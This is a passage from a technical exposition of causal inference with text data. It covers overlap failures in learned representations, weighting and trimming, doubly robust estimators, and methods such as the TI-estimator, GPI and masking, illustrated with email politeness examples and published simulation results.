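A representation can destroy overlap even if it contains no word that defines the treatment. Suppose half of the emails are polite, and there are 100 independent clues, such as a greeting or a complete sentence, each present in 60% of polite emails and 40% of curt ones. Knowing whether one clue is present moves the propensity from 0.5 to only 0.6 or 0.4. With all 100 clues, the best classifier is wrong on about 2% of emails, and only about 6% have propensities between 0.1 and 0.9.

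This puts two assumptions in conflict. As *A First Course in Causal Inference* explains, adding covariates usually makes it more plausible that there is no unmeasured confounding, but it also makes treatment easier to predict. D'Amour and colleagues show how demanding strict overlap becomes. For treated and untreated groups of equal size and $p$ covariates, it implies

$$\frac{1}{p}\sum_{k=1}^{p}\left|\mu_1^{(k)}-\mu_0^{(k)}\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{\lambda}{p}\left(\frac{1}{\eta(1-\eta)}-4\right)}.$$

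The left side is the average difference between the two groups' covariate means. On the right, $\lambda$ is the largest within-group variance along any direction in covariate space.

If the covariates are uncorrelated and each has a variance of 1, then $\lambda=1$. With a margin of $\eta=0.1$, strict overlap allows a single covariate's mean to differ by up to 2.67 standard deviations, but it limits the average difference across covariates to 0.10 for a vector of 768 numbers and 0.04 for one of 4,096.

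Real embeddings have correlated coordinates, which makes the limit looser. In the extreme case, all the coordinates repeat the same information, so $\lambda$ equals $p$ and the limit stays at 2.67 however long the vector is. But having few dimensions doesn't guarantee strict overlap. If even one coordinate is normally distributed in both groups, with different means, the propensities get arbitrarily close to 0 and 1 in the tails, and strict overlap fails for every margin.

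### Whether separability guarantees overlap

Imai and Nakamura prove that if the treatment feature and the remaining features $Z$ are separable, then $P(T=t \mid Z=z)>0$ for both values of $t$ and every $z$. This lemma seems to remove the problem. The proof is by contradiction: if one value of the treatment had probability zero given some $z$, then that $z$ would determine the treatment, contradicting separability.

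The proof works only if the possible texts are those that the data-generating process produces. Imai and Nakamura explain separability differently, as researchers being able to imagine biographies with and without military service while the confounding features stay constant. But a polite outage alert is easy to imagine, and its probability in the data is still zero if the servers never send one. If only texts that the process produces count as possible, separability already requires both kinds of text to occur for every $z$, which is nearly the same as assuming overlap.

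Continuous features need a further condition. If $Z$ includes a continuous sentiment score, each exact score has probability zero, and finding both polite and curt emails with similar scores doesn't establish the propensity at any one score. The lemma also doesn't bound the propensity away from 0 and 1, so it allows a propensity of one in a million. It also applies only to the true remaining features, and a representation fitted to the data may encode the treatment even when those features satisfy overlap.

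### Keeping confounders without keeping the treatment

A network trained to predict tone tends to keep information about the topic, but also about the word "please", which predicts tone perfectly. Training it only to predict replies is safer, but it may still keep "please" because politeness affects replies.

Sometimes the same word carries information about both tone and a confounder. Swearing makes an email curt, but it may also be the only sign that the customer has a severe problem. If the analyst keeps the swear words, they can predict tone too well for overlap to hold, but removing them discards information about severity, which is a confounder.

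*A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025) tests existing methods on texts known to satisfy overlap. The texts come from an experiment on intellectual humility, which includes admitting uncertainty and respecting other views. One group of participants wrote political arguments with or without humility, a second group edited them to reverse only this feature, and a third group rated both versions. Comparing versions of the same argument gave a benchmark for the true effect. The researchers then created 100 confounded datasets by selecting texts according to how respectful they were and adjusting the ratings to strengthen the confounding. The selection left both humble and non-humble texts at every level of respectfulness.

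Gui and Veitch's estimator, which adjusts for predicted outcomes, produced at least one estimated propensity of exactly 0 or 1 in every dataset, for all six outcomes. Limiting the propensities to between 0.1 and 0.9 made the effect estimates computable, but they stayed close to the unadjusted difference and missed the true effect. Inverse propensity weighting based on word counts consistently gave estimates within the benchmark's range.

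Poor overlap is probably only part of the explanation. In the one dataset for which Tierney and colleagues report the distribution, 67% to 85% of the language model's propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9, depending on the outcome, compared with 83% for word counts. They suspect that the language model's representation also failed to capture respectfulness. If so, a rich representation can keep the treatment while losing the confounder.

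### Diagnostics

The simplest check is a histogram of the estimated propensities for each group. A cluster of treated texts near 1 and untreated texts near 0 indicates that the representation has separated the groups. In the candidate study, two methods based on BERT gave all 5,291 ratings propensities below 0.01 or above 0.99. Their estimates of the effect of military service on a candidate's rating were −4.3 and +45.7 points out of 100.

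A histogram of propensities that shows good overlap is weaker evidence than one that shows poor overlap. A representation that keeps no information gives every email a propensity of 0.5, which looks like perfect overlap, but the estimate is 0.34. The histogram also depends on the propensity model, which can hide a separation between the groups if it is too simple or create a false one if it overfits. In one of Imai and Nakamura's simulations, the propensities from a BERT-based method covered a wide range, but the method's average error was 208 for a true effect between 10 and 20. They conclude that extreme propensities may not be a reliable warning for that method.

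Imai and Nakamura also use the independence-of-support score, proposed by Wang and Jordan in 2024, to measure whether the treated and untreated groups cover the same range of representations. The standardized score runs from 0 to 1 and can be read as the fraction of the range by which the groups would have to shift to overlap perfectly. For example, if a one-number summary of the representation runs from 0.2 to 1 for polite emails and from 0 to 0.8 for curt ones, the score is 0.2. In the candidate study, the score was 0.10 for Imai and Nakamura's own representation and 0.41 for the BERT-based ones.

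The score ignores how many texts fall in each part of the range. With the 99% accurate record of "please", every combination of topic, tone and recorded word occurs at least once, so the score would be 0 even though the standard error is 0.27. An analyst should therefore look at the score together with the histogram and the number of texts that carry most of the weight.

### Trimming, clipping and overlap weights

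When some texts have extreme propensities, analysts often drop those texts, limit the propensities or reweight the data. Each choice can change which effect they estimate. Suppose another company has 1,000 emails on three topics, with topic as the only confounder.

| Topic | Emails | Propensity | Polite emails answered | Curt emails answered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Billing | 400 | 0.50 | 90% | 70% | 0.20 |
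| Technical | 400 | 0.20 | 35% | 30% | 0.05 |
| Refunds | 200 | 0.98 | 90% | 60% | 0.30 |

The average effect is 0.16, but the estimate relies on four curt refund requests to represent all 200.

Trimming removes texts with extreme propensities. Keeping only texts with propensities from 0.1 to 0.9 leaves the billing and technical emails, for which the average effect is 0.125. This is a correct answer for a company that cares only about those topics. D'Amour and colleagues note that trimming generally changes the effect being estimated unless the effect is the same for everyone. With a learned representation, it may also be hard to say which texts remain, because a vector rather than a topic defines the excluded region.

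Clipping, also called winsorizing, keeps all the texts but replaces a propensity such as 0.98 with 0.9, which lowers the variance of the estimate but biases it. Each curt refund request then has a weight of 10 instead of 50, so the four of them represent 40 emails, while the polite refund requests still represent more than 200. The weighting formula gives 0.27, and rescaling the weights to sum to one within each group gives 0.18. Neither is the average effect for any group of emails, because the weighted polite and curt emails no longer have the same mix of topics.

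Overlap weights give each polite email a weight of $1-e$ and each curt email a weight of $e$. A topic's total weight is proportional to its size times $e(1-e)$, a factor that is largest when polite and curt emails are equally likely. Refund requests make up 20% of the emails but get 2% of the weight, and the estimated effect is 0.145. The weighting avoids an arbitrary cutoff and gives the polite and curt groups the same mix of topics, but few managers would ask about the effect for that particular mix.

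Sometimes we can choose a target that doesn't need the missing comparisons. A manager who wants to know what would happen if the curt writers became polite needs polite emails on every topic that has curt ones, but doesn't need curt emails on every topic that has polite ones. The four curt refund requests now represent only themselves, and there are 196 polite ones to compare them with. The effect for curt writers is 0.11.

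If a representation fully encodes the treatment, none of the three adjustments can repair the comparison, and the representation itself has to change. Every propensity is then 0 or 1, so trimming leaves no emails, overlap weights are all zero, and clipping with rescaled weights returns the raw difference in mean outcomes.

When the overlap violation is real, researchers can instead create the missing texts, as Tierney and colleagues' editors did. Every argument then has a counterpart, but the comparison depends on how well the editors change only the intended feature. In one example, an editor made an argument for gun control humbler and kept its phrase "weapons of murder", but also lengthened it from 25 words to 38 and turned its demand for a law "immediately" into a wish for one "soon".

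## Estimators that adjust for a summary of what predicts the outcome

If nobody can write the missing texts, the analyst needs a representation that keeps an email's topic, which is the confounder, but leaves out the word "please". One way to get it is to predict the outcome. Once we know an email's tone, its topic still helps predict whether it will get a reply, but the word "please" doesn't. A representation containing only what helps predict replies at a given tone can therefore keep the topic and drop the word.

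Gui and Veitch use this idea in their TI-estimator (short for "treatment ignorant"), and Imai and Nakamura use it in GenAI-Powered Inference (GPI). Both methods fit a model to predict the outcome, fit a propensity model to what the outcome model has learned, and combine the two models in a doubly robust estimate.

### The doubly robust score

Write $B$ for the adjustment representation, $\hat\mu_1(B)$ and $\hat\mu_0(B)$ for the predicted outcomes with and without the treatment feature, and $\hat e(B)$ for the estimated propensity. The score for text $i$ is

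$$\psi_i=\hat\mu_1(B_i)-\hat\mu_0(B_i)+\frac{T_i\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_1(B_i))}{\hat e(B_i)}-\frac{(1-T_i)\,(Y_i-\hat\mu_0(B_i))}{1-\hat e(B_i)},$$

and the estimate of the average treatment effect is the mean score. The first two terms are the outcome model's own estimate of the effect. The third takes the model's errors on texts with the feature and weights them so that those texts represent the whole collection. The fourth does the same for texts without it.

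Suppose an outcome model for the first table of emails ignores topic and predicts a reply rate of 0.72 for every polite email and 0.38 for every curt one. The first two terms then give the raw difference, 0.34. The propensity model is correct and assigns 0.8 to billing emails and 0.2 to technical ones.

| Emails | Answered | Predicted | Error | Weight | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polite, billing | 320 | 288 | +32 | 1.25 | +40 |
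| Polite, technical | 40 | 72 | −32 | 5 | −160 |
| Curt, billing | 70 | 38 | +32 | 5 | +160 |
| Curt, technical | 120 | 152 | −32 | 1.25 | −40 |

The weighted errors sum to −120 for the polite emails and +120 for the curt ones. Dividing each sum by 1,000 and subtracting the curt correction from the polite one changes the estimate to 0.34 − 0.12 − 0.12 = 0.10, which is correct. If instead the outcome model is right and the propensity model is wrong, the errors average zero in every row, so the wrong weights don't bias the estimate. If both models ignore topic, the estimate stays at 0.34.

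When both models are only slightly wrong, the bias in the estimated average outcome with the feature is

$$E\left[\big(\hat\mu_1(B)-\mu_1(B)\big)\left(1-\frac{e(B)}{\hat e(B)}\right)\right],$$

where $\mu_1$ and $e$ are the true functions. A similar formula holds for the outcome without the feature. Because the formula multiplies the two errors, predictions that are off by 0.05 and propensities that are off by 10% produce a bias of at most about 0.005.

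This protection does not cover a confounder that $B$ omits. If $B$ omits topic, the score still gives 0.34 even when both models are correct given $B$.

### Cross-fitting and confidence intervals

A flexible model can memorize which emails in its training data got replies. Its errors on those emails are then zero, so the last two terms of the score correct nothing. Double machine learning avoids this by cross-fitting. The analyst divides the emails into, say, five parts, trains both models on four of them and calculates scores for the fifth. Repeating this for each part gives every email a score from models that were not trained on it.

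The standard error is the standard deviation of the scores divided by $\sqrt n$, and a 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. The interval is valid only if the bias is small compared with the standard error, which shrinks in proportion to $n^{-1/2}$. Since the bias is a product of two errors, it shrinks faster than the standard error if each of the two shrinks faster than $n^{-1/4}$. For example, sixteen times as much data cuts the standard error to a quarter, and if it also cuts each model's error to less than half, the bias falls to less than a quarter.

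When an estimate uses the outcome model alone, the model's error enters it directly rather than through such a product. That error would then have to shrink faster than $n^{-1/2}$, which is too much to expect of a large neural network.

TextCause, the method of Pryzant and colleagues, has this problem. Apart from its corrections for mislabelled texts, it predicts each text's outcome with and without the feature and averages the differences. The obvious confidence interval is based only on how much these differences vary from text to text, so it ignores any error in the fitted model. If a network predicted that politeness adds 0.10 to the outcome for every email, the interval would have zero width, even if the true effect were 0.20. Retraining the network on many resampled datasets would measure the missing uncertainty, but Gui and Veitch point out that this can require too much computation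 to be practical with modern language models.

In the consumer complaints, an outcome-only estimate of the effect of politeness on a timely response was 19.5 percentage points, with an interval from 19.1 to 19.9. The TI-estimator gave 20.0 points, with an interval about seven times as wide.

### The TI-estimator

The TI-estimator adds three output layers, or heads, to DistilBERT, a small version of BERT. Two heads predict the outcome, one for texts without the feature, $\hat Q(0,X)$, and one for texts with it, $\hat Q(1,X)$. The third predicts the treatment, which is whether the text has the feature. As in *Adapting Text Embeddings for Causal Inference*, training penalizes errors in predicting the outcome, the treatment and hidden words. This three-headed design, called DragonNet, extends Shalit and colleagues' TARNet, which has a shared representation and two outcome heads but no treatment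 head.

After training, the method discards the third head's predictions and adjusts only for two numbers for each text, $\hat\eta(X)=(\hat Q(0,X),\hat Q(1,X))$. A separate model then estimates the propensity score from these two numbers.

Gui and Veitch prove that the two numbers are enough to identify their target, the controlled direct effect for texts that have the feature. They assume that readers perceive what writers intend, that the text contains all the common causes of perceived tone and outcome, and that there is overlap given the parts of the text that depend on other properties, $X_{T\wedge Z}$ and $X_Z$. Then

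$$\text{CDE}=E_{X\mid T=1}\big[E[Y\mid\eta(X),T=1]-E[Y\mid\eta(X),T=0]\big],\qquad \eta(X)=\big(Q(0,X),Q(1,X)\big),$$

where $Q(t,X)=E[Y\mid T=t,X]$.

Adjusting for $X_{T\wedge Z}$ and $X_Z$ blocks every backdoor path, so comparing polite and curt emails that match on both gives the direct effect. The purely polite wording, $X_T$, affects replies only by making the email polite. Once we fix the tone, $Q$ therefore depends only on $X_{T\wedge Z}$ and $X_Z$, and emails with the same pair of expected outcomes are comparable even if their wording differs. Finally, the propensity given $\eta(X)$ lies strictly between 0 and 1 because it is an average of propensities given $X_{T\wedge Z}$ and $X_Z$, which all lie strictly between 0 and 1.

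In the first table of emails, $\eta$ is (0.70, 0.80) for billing emails and (0.30, 0.40) for technical ones, whether or not they contain "please". It reveals the topic but not the tone, and the propensities are again 0.8 and 0.2.

Because the target is the effect for polite emails, only their curt outcomes are missing, and the doubly robust estimate simplifies to

$$\hat\tau^{\text{TI}}=\frac{1}{n_1}\left[\sum_{i:\,T_i=1}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)-\sum_{i:\,T_i=0}\frac{\hat g_i}{1-\hat g_i}\big(Y_i-\hat Q_0(X_i)\big)\right],$$

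where $n_1$ is the number of polite emails, $\hat Q_0(X)$ is short for $\hat Q(0,X)$ and $\hat g_i$ is the propensity given the two predictions.

Suppose the head for curt emails predicts 0.60 for billing and 0.35 for technical questions, instead of 0.70 and 0.30. The polite emails got 360 replies, and this head predicts they would have got 275 if they had been curt, a difference of 0.17 per email. But curt billing emails, which each have a weight of 4, got ten more replies than predicted, and curt technical emails, which each have a weight of 0.25, got twenty fewer. The correction is (40 − 5)/500 = 0.07, and subtracting it gives an estimate of 0.10.

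The correction works because the inaccurate predictions still distinguish the two topics. Gui and Veitch show that any one-to-one transformation of each expected outcome would work equally well. But if both heads ignored topic, they would give every email the same two predictions, every propensity would be 0.5, and the estimate would be 0.34. The propensity model uses the outcome model's predictions, so errors in the outcome model can make both models wrong.

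### How the TI-estimator performed

Gui and Veitch tested the method on 10,685 Amazon music reviews with simulated outcomes. The treatment was a five-star rating rather than one or two stars, and the confounder was whether the product was a CD. Without adjustment, the bias was about 1.07 with low confounding and 2.14 with high confounding. The table gives the average bias and the share of 95% confidence intervals that contained the true effect.

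| Noise | True effect | Confounding | Outcome only: bias | Coverage | TI-estimator: bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | Low | 0.100 | 0% | 0.069 | 57% |
| Low | 1 | High | 0.376 | 0% | 0.059 | 84% |
| Low | 0 | Low | 0.076 | 2% | 0.114 | 57% |
| Low | 0 | High | 0.326 | 0% | 0.074 | 79% |
| High | 1 | Low | 0.563 | 0% | 0.088 | 87% |
| High | 1 | High | 0.548 | 0% | 0.049 | 80% |
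| High | 0 | Low | 0.502 | 0% | 0.002 | 77% |
| High | 0 | High | 0.498 | 0% | 0.089 | 81% |

The TI-estimator had less bias in seven of the eight settings. Its intervals were much better than the outcome-only ones but still too narrow. Coverage was close to 95% in the half of the simulated datasets where the outcome predictions were most accurate, so Gui and Veitch attribute the remaining undercoverage to prediction error. An analyst with real data can't make the same check, because the true expected outcomes are unknown.

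The choice of propensity model also mattered more than the theory suggests. The model has only two inputs, so even nearest neighbours should be good enough in large samples. In these simulations, however, nearest neighbours gave coverage between 0% and 39%, while logistic regression did about as well as the Gaussian process model used in the table.

### GPI

GPI begins with the texts themselves. Imai and Nakamura use Llama 3, an open language model with eight billion parameters, and proceed as follows:

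1. The model writes each text from a prompt, or repeats an existing text word for word.
2. The researchers turn off random sampling, so that the same hidden states always produce the same text. This is deterministic decoding.
3. They show each text to a randomly chosen reader, record the response, and code whether the text has the treatment feature.
4. They save the hidden state $R$ at the text's last token (a word or part of a word), which is a vector of 4,096 numbers.
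5. They train a TARNet that compresses $R$ into a shorter vector $f(R)$ and predicts the response from it, with one head for each value of the treatment feature.
6. They fit a propensity model to $f(R)$, using data on which the TARNet did not train, and calculate doubly robust scores on a further part of the data.

They call $f(R)$ a deconfounder, a word that Wang and Blei use for a different quantity. The network minimizes only the error in predicting responses,

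$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big\{Y_i-\mu_{T_i}(f(R_i))\big\}^2.$$

The identification theorem requires a deconfounder to satisfy $E[Y\mid T=t,f(R)]=E[Y\mid T=t,R]$, which means that the full hidden state adds nothing to the prediction. It also requires overlap given $f(R)$, and separability between $f(R)$ and the treatment feature. Then

$$E[Y(t)]=E_R\big[E[Y\mid T=t,f(R)]\big].$$

Deterministic decoding makes the text a function of $R$. With random sampling, the text would also depend on noise that $R$ does not record, and this noise could confound the comparison. The remaining features are functions of the text, so under deterministic decoding they are also functions of $R$ and form one valid deconfounder. Random assignment makes the readers of different texts comparable. Any other deconfounder that meets the conditions gives the same predictions and therefore the same effect, so the network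 does not have to recover the true remaining features.

*GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data*, by Nakamura and Imai, extends the method to longer texts by using a deconfounder for each segment, and *Leveraging Generative Artificial Intelligence for Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* (2025) applies the same design to images.

### Predictions that the data never check

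Both methods train each outcome head only on texts with one value of the treatment feature and then apply it to all texts. A network can therefore fit the recorded replies perfectly and still estimate the effect incorrectly.

Suppose a network compresses each email into a single digit. For polite emails, 1 means billing and 0 means technical, but for curt emails the code is reversed.

| Digit | Polite emails | Answered | Curt emails | Answered |
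|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 (billing) | 80% | 400 (technical) | 30% |
| 0 | 100 (technical) | 40% | 100 (billing) | 70% |

With a separate head for each tone, this digit predicts replies exactly as well as the topic does. Every propensity is 0.5, so a histogram would show perfect overlap. But the adjusted estimate is 0.8 × 0.50 + 0.2 × (−0.30) = 0.34, which is the same as the raw difference.

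Separability rules out this representation, because the digit changes with tone even when the topic stays the same. The training loss does not rule it out, and it also does not penalize a representation that records tone alongside topic, which would violate overlap. A real network is unlikely to reverse its code completely, since the words that indicate a billing question are mostly the same in polite and curt emails. Milder versions are quite possible when tone changes how people describe their problems. The TI-estimator has the same weakness, because its curt head's predictions for polite emails cannot be checked against the data.

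### Simulated biographies

Imai and Nakamura compared GPI with two BERT-based methods on their 4,000 generated biographies. One method used only an outcome model, and the other followed Gui and Veitch. The true effect of military background on the simulated rating was again between 10 and 20, and the rating also depended on the text's sentiment and on a topic about politics and education. The figures below, from their appendix, are for the version of GPI in which Llama repeated the finished biographies.

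| Confounding | Unadjusted: bias | Outcome only, BERT: bias | Coverage | TI-estimator, BERT: bias | Coverage | GPI: bias | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 3.61 | 1.17 | 12% | 0.58 | 93% | −0.26 | 92% |
| Moderate | 7.95 | 3.44 | 5% | 2.09 | 92% | −1.05 | 93% |
| Strong | 86.0 | 112 | 0% | 208 | 26% | −15.1 | 92% |

GPI had the least bias throughout, but under strong confounding its bias was still about as large as the effect. Its intervals had good coverage in that setting because they were 96 points wide on average, which makes the coverage less useful. All 200 simulations for each setting used the same biographies and varied only the noise in the ratings, so they did not test how much the results depend on the particular texts.

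The outcome-only figures also need some caution. Under weak confounding, the reported root mean squared error (1.00) is smaller than the reported bias (1.17), which is impossible if both figures come from the same estimates.

### The candidate-biography experiment

The real ratings come from the candidate study, which Fong and Grimmer published in 2016. They took the 1,246 biographies from Wikipedia and used a topic model to discover ten features that might affect the 1,886 voters' ratings. Imai and Nakamura instead chose military background in advance and coded it by keyword. After dropping some ratings with empty texts, they had 5,291 left, 362 of them for biographies with a military background.

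They had Llama 3 repeat each biography and applied GPI with two-fold cross-fitting. An earlier analysis, which Imai and Nakamura presented in March 2025, also counted the word "war" as a sign of military background. The two analyses may differ in other details.

| Method | Effect with "war" (95% interval) | Effect without "war" (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| GPI | 5.5 (2.8 to 8.1) | 4.9 (1.9 to 8.6) |
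| Outcome only, BERT | −2.6 (−2.6 to −2.5) | −4.3 (−4.3 to −4.2) |
| TI-estimator, BERT | −67.8 (−110.0 to −25.6) | 45.7 (33.7 to 57.7) |

The TI-estimator's two estimates differed by more than 100 points on a 100-point scale, so neither is credible here. GPI's result was stable and plausible, and it had the same sign as the association that Fong and Grimmer found. None of this shows that GPI's result is correct, because the true effect is unknown.

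GPI's interval may also be too narrow. Each biography has about four ratings, so the 362 military ratings probably come from fewer than 100 biographies, but the analysis treats the ratings as independent. If the cross-fitting split the data by rating rather than by biography, the network would also have trained on some of the biographies it later scored.

The Hong Kong experiment is a better check because its designers combined passages at random, so estimates from an ordinary regression on the seven features should be close to the truth. Imai and Nakamura compared the methods' estimates of the effect of mentioning past US commitments.

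| Method | First wave (95% interval) | Second wave (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Regression benchmark | 5.2 (1.8 to 8.6) | 2.7 (0.3 to 5.1) |
| GPI | 6.2 (2.8 to 9.6) | 2.0 (−0.8 to 4.9) |
| Outcome only, BERT | 26.6 (25.5 to 27.7) | 1.7 (1.3 to 2.0) |
| TI-estimator, BERT | 24.4 (20.2 to 28.6) | 2.8 (−0.5 to 6.1) |

In the first wave, the BERT-based methods introduced a large error that the design had avoided. In the second wave, all the methods were close to the benchmark. But random combination leaves little confounding to remove, so an estimator that made no adjustment would probably pass this test. The result is good evidence that GPI does not create bias, but weak evidence that it removes confounding.

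### Whether to train the representation to predict the treatment

Gui and Veitch train their network to predict the treatment feature, and Imai and Nakamura do not. Imai and Nakamura argue that such training destroys overlap. If $f(R)$ preserves everything in $R$ that predicts the treatment, then

$$P(T=1\mid f(R))=P(T=1\mid R),$$

and the right side is always 0 or 1, because the hidden state determines the text and the text determines the feature. They therefore learn the deconfounder from the outcome alone and fit the propensity model afterwards.

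Gui and Veitch keep the treatment head because the network might otherwise discard confounding information when simplifying the text. Their propensity model uses only the two predicted outcomes, so Imai and Nakamura's argument does not directly apply. But if the shared representation records tone, the curt head's predictions for polite emails could be unusual enough to reveal the tone.

Neubrander and colleagues also favour predicting the treatment, since confounders by definition help to predict it, but they first hide from the network the words that define the treatment. Predicting the outcome alone may not be enough. Suppose 80% of polite emails and 20% of curt ones come from customers who attach a screenshot, and a screenshot raises the reply rate by 0.05. Ignoring screenshots biases the comparison by 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.03, almost a third of the true effect of politeness. But with reply rates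 near 50%, screenshots account for less than 0.2% of the variation in replies within each group, so recording them would barely improve the predictions of a network trained only on replies. It would greatly improve the predictions of a network trained on tone, because screenshots alone identify the tone of 80% of emails.

The simulations that favour GPI do not test this case. In their moderate setting, the confounders' coefficients were 100 and the noise had a standard deviation of 1, so no network could predict the ratings well without the confounders.

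Neubrander and colleagues came closest to a direct test. They simulated outcomes for about 13,500 sets of Amazon health product reviews, with positive rather than negative wording as the treatment. They ran TextCause without a treatment head and calculated an outcome-only estimate from the TI-estimator's network, which has a treatment head. Both used DistilBERT. The table gives the average bias.

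| Outcome and confounding | Unadjusted | TextCause, no treatment head | TI network, treatment head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary, low | 0.151 | 0.153 | 0.189 |
| Binary, high | 0.235 | 0.237 | 0.212 |
| Continuous, low | 0.606 | 0.522 | 0.182 |
| Continuous, high | 1.060 | 0.778 | 0.179 |

With continuous outcomes, the network with the treatment head eliminated most of the bias, and TextCause eliminated little. With binary outcomes, neither helped much. Other settings also differ between the two programs, so the treatment head may not explain the whole difference, but the results support the concern that training on the outcome alone loses confounders.

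The same simulations also support Imai and Nakamura's worry. At least 85% of the TI-estimator's propensities were exactly 0 or 1, and typically only 2% to 6% were between 0.1 and 0.9. Neubrander and colleagues estimated the propensities with a random forest rather than the Gaussian process that Gui and Veitch recommend, which may have made the problem worse. But Imai and Nakamura used a Gaussian process in the candidate study, and all the estimated propensities were still close to 0 or 1.

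Overlap is not always this poor. When Neubrander and colleagues studied hedging in consumer complaints, 71% of the TI-estimator's propensities were between 0.1 and 0.9. Imai and Nakamura's equation describes a network that predicts the treatment perfectly, and a real network may be much less accurate.

The two groups also disagree about what TextCause does. Imai and Nakamura describe its code as training a treatment head and included one in their comparison. Neubrander and colleagues report that the code contains such a head but gives it zero weight in the loss. TextCause did badly in both studies, with the head in one and without it in the other, so its poor results cannot settle the dispute.

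Leaving the head out seems reasonable when the important confounders strongly affect the outcome. When their effects are small and the outcome is noisy, an analyst who leaves the head out should check whether the representation still predicts any confounders that people can label by hand.

### What the model's own hidden states add

Imai and Nakamura attribute much of GPI's advantage to its use of the "true" representation, the hidden states that produced the text. In principle, these states cannot have lost a confounder, because the model computes the whole text from them. But the same is true of the text itself and of any other encoding from which one could recover the text.

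The guarantee also applies to the hidden states for all the tokens, while in practice GPI keeps only the last token's hidden state. That vector isn't guaranteed to preserve every detail of a biography, though it may summarize the biography well. Imai and Nakamura describe using it as an approximation that generally works, and they suggest a sensitivity analysis when the confounding features may be too complex for it to capture.

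Their simulations give some evidence that the hidden states from writing a text have no advantage over those from repeating it. The states from repeating the biographies gave slightly more precise estimates than those from writing them, with intervals averaging 6.9 points wide instead of 9.0 under moderate confounding. This is convenient for researchers with existing texts, since repeating them is the only option.

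GPI is faster than the BERT-based methods because it leaves the language model unchanged and trains only a small network on its vectors. In the biography experiment, this training took about a minute, while the BERT-based methods, which retrain the language model, took more than an hour and a half.

The gain in accuracy is harder to attribute because GPI differs from the BERT-based methods in the size and quality of its language model, in leaving that model unchanged, in having no treatment head, and in where its hidden states come from. To test whether the source of the hidden states matters, a researcher could give GPI's small network the vectors that a different model of similar quality computes when it reads the biographies instead of generating them. If the estimates were just as good, any strong language model would work, and the texts would not have to pass through a generator.

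## Removing the feature from the representation before adjusting

An analyst can remove the word "please" before comparing the emails, rather than rely on a network trained on replies to ignore it. Several methods do this by removing the treatment feature from the adjustment representation and trying to leave everything else intact.

It is hard to know how much to remove. Confounders also predict the treatment, so removing everything that predicts an email's tone would remove its topic too. Adjusting for what is left would then give the raw difference from the first table, 0.34. Neubrander and colleagues therefore remove only the words that define the treatment, a step they call masking.

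### Deleting the defining words

Write $X^-$ for an email after deletion and $Z$ for its confounders. Suppose that, among emails with the same $Z$, the remaining words say nothing about tone: $T \perp X^- \mid Z$. Then for any representation $B$ computed from $X^-$,

$$P(T=1\mid B)=E\big[P(T=1\mid Z)\,\big|\,B\big].$$

Deleting the feature preserves overlap, by the same averaging argument as for the TI-estimator. If the true propensities are all 0.2 or 0.8, as in the first table, their average must lie between 0.2 and 0.8, however detailed the representation is.

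The theorem does not guarantee that the confounders remain, since deleting the whole email would also satisfy its condition. The condition is also hard to meet. Suppose 95% of polite emails and 5% of curt ones end with "Kind regards", whatever the topic, and the sign-off has no effect on replies. If the analyst deletes only "please", the propensity for a billing email with this sign-off is 0.76/0.77 = 0.99. We could meet the condition by counting the sign-off as part of $Z$, but the true propensities would then be nearly 0 and 1.

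Neubrander and colleagues tested deletion on simulated documents with 20 topics, modelled on Associated Press articles. Two topics, with 100 words each, defined the treated and untreated documents, and the other 18 were potential confounders. In the unmasked analysis, they adjusted for all 20 fitted topics. In the masked analysis, they deleted the most typical words of the two defining topics and fitted 18 topics to the remaining words. The true effect was 0.5. Without adjustment, the estimate had a bias of 0.110 and a root mean squared error (RMSE) of 0.121. The table covers 1,000 simulations.

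| Estimator | Unmasked: bias | RMSE | Masked: bias | RMSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome regression | 0.019 | 0.078 | 0.009 | 0.054 |
| Inverse propensity weighting | 0.090 | 0.121 | 0.009 | 0.055 |
| Doubly robust | 0.020 | 0.083 | 0.009 | 0.055 |

Masking cut the average share of documents with propensities outside 0.1 to 0.9 from 99.98% to 1.7%. It gave the more accurate estimate in 83% of simulations for weighting, but in only 64% for outcome regression and 62% for the doubly robust estimator. Outcome regression did fairly well even without masking because the simulated outcomes were linear in the topics, so the regression extrapolated correctly to comparisons that the data lacked. Masking also helped when the researchers fitted the wrong number of topics.

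### Replacing words for a language model

Deletion suits topic models, which ignore word order. Language models use the whole sentence, so for them Neubrander and colleagues replace each defining word with the placeholder that BERT uses for hidden words. But if every polite email contains "please" and no curt one does, the placeholder itself reveals which emails are polite.

Their solution is to train the network on masked texts but compute the final representations from the original ones. They prove that this can restore overlap, using an example in which the network responds to the placeholder but not to "please", because the word never appeared in its training texts. A pretrained model has already processed "please" many times before this training begins, so it may not behave like the network in the proof.

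The network is DistilBERT with heads that predict the outcome and the treatment. During training, a penalty discourages the treatment head from giving propensities $\hat g$ outside a chosen range from $\alpha$ to $1-\alpha$:

$$E\big[(\alpha-\hat g)^2\,\mathbf 1\{\hat g<\alpha\}+(\hat g-1+\alpha)^2\,\mathbf 1\{\hat g>1-\alpha\}\big].$$

The final estimate is the average difference between the two outcome predictions on held-out texts, without a doubly robust correction.

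The Amazon review simulations compared this method with the TI-estimator. The table gives the RMSE of each, using the version of the TI-estimator that did best for each type of outcome. That version trimmed extreme propensities for binary outcomes and clipped them for continuous ones.

| Outcome and confounding | Unadjusted | TI-estimator | Masking and penalty | Masking only | Penalty only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
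| Binary, low | 0.152 | 0.155 | 0.062 | 0.061 | 0.105 |
| Binary, high | 0.235 | 0.167 | 0.107 | 0.071 | 0.149 |
| Continuous, low | 0.606 | 0.157 | 0.140 | 0.117 | 0.126 |
| Continuous, high | 1.060 | 0.205 | 0.210 | 0.227 | 0.255 |

In the last setting, the TI-estimator had a slightly smaller error than the full method but a larger bias (0.163 against −0.067). In the second setting, the full method had the smaller error. Its bias was about twice the TI-estimator's (0.100 against 0.049), but its estimates varied much less.

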